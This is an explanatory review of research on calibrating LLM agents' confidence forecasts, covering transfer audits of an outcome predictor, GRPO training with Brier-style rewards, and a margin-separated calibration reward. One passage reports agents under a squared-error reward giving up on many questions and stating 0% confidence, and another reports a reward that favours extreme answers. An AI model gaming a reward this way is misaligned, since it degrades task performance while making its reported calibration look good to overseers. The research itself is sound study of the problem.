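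In September 2026, Cao's *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* tested how well an external predictor transfers between agents. The audit did not examine the agents' own confidence. The predictor reads an agent's actions and the replies to them, and estimates the chances of success and failure. Platt scaling calibrates both estimates, and the predictor commits to an outcome as soon as one of them reaches 95%.

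The data were 4,989 runs by ten agents on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each agent in turn, Cao trained and calibrated the predictor on the other nine. For the runs it predicted would succeed, the predictor's average forecast was 96.6%, and 94.7% of them did, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. But for GPT-5-mini, only 78.3% of the 235 runs it predicted would succeed did, and the gap was 18.6 points. That agent accounted for about 51 of the 132 incorrect predictions of success.

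A new agent's success rate may differ from that of the agents in the training data, and there is a standard correction for this. It shifts every forecast's log-odds by the same amount:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(*r*), where *r* = (new agent's odds of success) / (training agents' odds of success)

If the training agents succeeded in 70% of runs and the new agent succeeds in 40%, *r* is 0.29 and a forecast of 95% becomes 84%. Cao applied this correction using each agent's true success rate, which an operator would have to estimate. The gap for GPT-5-mini fell only from 0.186 to 0.142. Cao also retrained the predictor with both GPT-5-mini and a second agent left out, once for each possible second agent, and the median corrected gap was 0.138. Raising the threshold for a call widened the gap, from 0.113 at a threshold of 90% to 0.170 at 97.5%.

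Most agents did not have this problem. When one predictor scored two new agents, the median difference between their corrected gaps was 0.018 for success calls and 0.039 for failure calls. Both were below 0.05, the threshold Cao had set in advance for evidence of a broad problem. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only other agent whose large gap persisted throughout the tests, and that gap was for failure calls.

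Cao could not establish the same pattern on TerminalBench, where the predictor never predicted success for GPT-5-mini. The audit also did not test recalibration on the new agent's own runs, which would remove an average gap if there were enough of them. About 100 labelled runs above the threshold would measure a success rate near 80% to within eight percentage points. That check is worth making for each new agent, because a small average gap can hide a large one.

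### Rewarding honest forecasts

In October 2026, Hathidara reported trying to improve the forecasts themselves by training agents on the outcomes of whole runs. The method uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how they compare. In live training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks in every round, for 120 rounds. Each attempt's outcome served as the label for all its steps.

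Once the outcome *Y* is known, the confidence *c* that the agent stated at each step earns this reward:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This is 1 minus the squared error in the Brier score. Suppose the true chance of success at that step is *p*. The expected reward is then:

*p* × (1 − (1 − *c*)²) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when *c* = *p*. With a 30% chance of success, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.79, stating 0% gives 0.70 and stating 90% gives 0.43. A reward of 1 − |*c* − *Y*| would not encourage honesty, because its expected value in the same case is 0.70 − 0.40*c*, which is highest when the agent states 0%.

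In the live experiments, however, all four versions of the reward added a bonus to the honest reward, along with a small reward for writing the confidence in the right format. Two versions paid a bonus of 0.4*c*(1 − *c*) to keep the stated confidence *c* away from 0% and 100%. This bonus moves the best answer from the true chance of success, *p*, to (*p* + 0.2) / 1.4, so an agent with a 5% chance of success does best by stating 18%. The other two versions paid a bonus for confidence that differed from the average for the same task.

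### Training on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded runs, one for each game. The model read the beginning of a run and wrote the next action and a confidence. Training rewarded it for matching the recorded action, using the right format and being well calibrated. The table gives AUROCs on runs not used in training.

| Forecast | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
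| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence after removing what step number and length predict | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training raised the AUROC of the stated confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful run, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before. But a forecast from step number and output length alone did better in ALFWorld and TextWorld. The last row shows that the trained confidence also contained information beyond these two measures. The adjustment used in that row left the untrained model's confidence near chance, at 0.48 to 0.53.

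Part of the improvement came from teaching the model to state a confidence at all. The untrained model often left it out, and Hathidara counted a missing value as 50%. On steps where the untrained model did state one, its AUROC was already 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. The WebShop result is less precise because the test data contained only about 20 successes.

The form of the calibration reward made little difference to AUROC on WebShop. Six versions scored between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when the model was rewarded only for the task. One of the six was the absolute-error reward, which favours extreme answers. AUROC measures only the order of the probabilities, so this reward's good result doesn't show that they are calibrated.

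### Training live agents

In the live ALFWorld experiments, the agent chose its own actions during training, and Hathidara then tested it on 128 new tasks. The table compares the untrained agent, a control trained only to use the right format, and agents trained with each of the four calibration rewards. "Balanced" rewards give successes and failures equal total weight within each group of attempts.

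| Training | ECE, all steps | Average confidence | AUROC, first three steps | Within-task AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.419 | 0.475 | 0.689 | 0.606 |
| Format only | 0.429 | 0.474 | 0.708 | 0.571 |
| Brier, mid-scale bonus | 0.115 | 0.161 | 0.761 | 0.585 |
| Balanced Brier, mid-scale bonus | 0.114 | 0.163 | 0.765 | 0.657 |
| Brier, bonus for differing | 0.054 | 0.085 | 0.790 | 0.661 |
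| Balanced Brier, bonus for differing | 0.053 | 0.082 | 0.737 | 0.587 |

ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, mostly because average confidence fell. About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs were longer, so only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs. An agent whose confidence equalled this share at every step would have an ECE near zero. Its Brier score would be between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the four trained agents. The mid-scale bonus may explain why two of the agents remained about ten percentage points overconfident.

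Early forecasts became more useful. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49% before training. The task success rate stayed at about 20%. Forecasts did not improve in the format-only control, so the calibration reward was probably responsible for the gain.

These gains came mainly from ranking tasks against one another. Between-task AUROC in the first three steps rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though the increase was statistically clear for only one reward. Within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test, did not clearly improve for any reward. On tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training, the estimated changes were all slightly negative, with wide intervals.

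The training method helps explain this result. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers confidence at every step without providing a contrast between good and bad attempts. All attempts at a task start with the same input, so the best forecast before the agent chooses an action is the task's success rate. In a test that always used the model's most likely output, the untrained agent stated 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. Training raised the AUROC of first-step confidence from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

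In live TextWorld training, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. Within-task AUROC in the first three steps improved by 0.070 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.130) on tasks that allowed a direct comparison, but AUROC over whole runs did not improve. Hathidara could not determine whether the early improvement came from the calibration reward or from the agent stating its confidence in the right format more often.

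The live WebShop test was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in only 0.9% of runs before training and 1.6% afterwards. Only two or three tasks had both a success and a failure, too few to measure within-task AUROC. In a test of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in ALFWorld, pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the interval for the change (−0.016 to +0.073) included zero. The evidence covers only two models from one family, and each live version was trained once.

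### Entropy before and after training

Training can also change how a signal relates to success, even when it does not reward that signal. The next table compares stated confidence with token entropy in the experiments on recorded runs, with low entropy treated as a sign of success. Its trained ALFWorld values come from an earlier point in training than those in the previous section's table of recorded runs.

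| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Entropy before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Confidence after training | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Entropy after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

Before training, entropy forecast success better than stated confidence in all three environments. After training, stated confidence did better in all three, and entropy ranked runs worse than chance in TextWorld and WebShop. Hathidara attributes the reversal to the model becoming more certain of its tokens overall, and most certain on the steps of failed runs. In ALFWorld, average entropy fell from 0.145 to 0.025.

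The calibration reward may not have caused the reversal. The model also earned a reward for reproducing recorded actions, including those from failed runs, and this could have made it more certain of bad actions. An experiment with only the action reward would help separate the two effects. The live experiments did not measure entropy, so they can't show whether the reversal also occurs when an agent learns from its own runs.

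Because of this reversal, a curve that an operator fitted to entropy before an update may be wrong afterwards. If low entropy used to indicate success and now indicates failure, the old curve gives the highest forecasts of success to the runs most likely to fail. The operator would need new labelled runs to detect the change and refit the curve.

### Rewarding confidence in the final answer

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan and colleagues train an agent that states its confidence once, together with its answer. The reward depends on whether that answer is correct. In question answering, a correct answer also means that the run succeeded. But unlike Hathidara's agent, this agent gets no practice at forecasting success before it has an answer.

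The researchers trained small open-weight models to search a copy of Wikipedia, in response to the overconfidence they had found in search agents. One reward combined correctness with the squared error of the confidence *q*:

reward = *Y* − *λ*(*q* − *Y*)²

With *λ* = 1, this reward lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The ECE of 0.091 and AUROC of 0.941 would look excellent without the accuracy figure, but failures are easy to forecast when an agent gives up on many questions and states 0% confidence.

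Xuan and colleagues attribute the collapse to overlap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. With *λ* = 1 and a stated confidence of 0%, a right answer and a wrong one both earn zero. An agent that honestly reports its chance *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Raising *p* from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03, which gives the agent little reason to improve on hard questions. Hathidara's live reward combines success and squared error in the same proportion, yet task success did not fall, so this reward does not always cause a collapse.

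Their alternative, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR), keeps the two kinds of answer apart:

- A correct answer earns 1 + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²), which is at least 1.
- A wrong answer earns −0.5 × *q*², which is at most 0.

Even the least confident correct answer therefore gets a higher reward than any wrong one. Reporting confidence honestly still maximises the expected reward, which becomes *p* + 0.5*p*². The same increase in *p* from 10% to 20% now adds 0.115 to the expected reward.

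MSCR improved ECE and AUROC in all nine combinations and lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303 and its AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699. The gain in AUROC is the stronger evidence for training, because recalibration could not have produced it. For ECE, the paper compares MSCR only with a temperature fixed at 1.5, and a fitted Platt curve might have achieved a lower ECE than either.

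The trained agent may also have used its confidence to mark answers as right or wrong rather than to estimate how likely they were to be right. Its ECE and Brier score on Natural Questions were both 0.303, and the two would be equal if it stated only 0% or 100%. In one published example, the trained agent gave a wrong date for the renaming of Bombay with 0% confidence, while the version trained only for accuracy stated 100%.

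MSCR also improved both measures for an agent that solves mathematics problems by running code. On MATH-500, the ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057, while the AUROC rose only from 0.622 to 0.636. On the harder AIME 2025 competition problems, the AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.695, but the ECE was still 0.519.

Gains in calibration carried over to a live web-search service more reliably than gains in ranking. ECE fell for all three models in the main experiment, but AUROC rose only for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.659 to 0.823. AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.790 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.825 to 0.765 for Qwen3-4B. A 14-billion-parameter model improved on both measures.

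On BrowseComp, training lowered Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.823 to 0.071. The trained agent answered 6.5% of the questions correctly, so forecasting 0% for every question would have given an ECE of 0.065.
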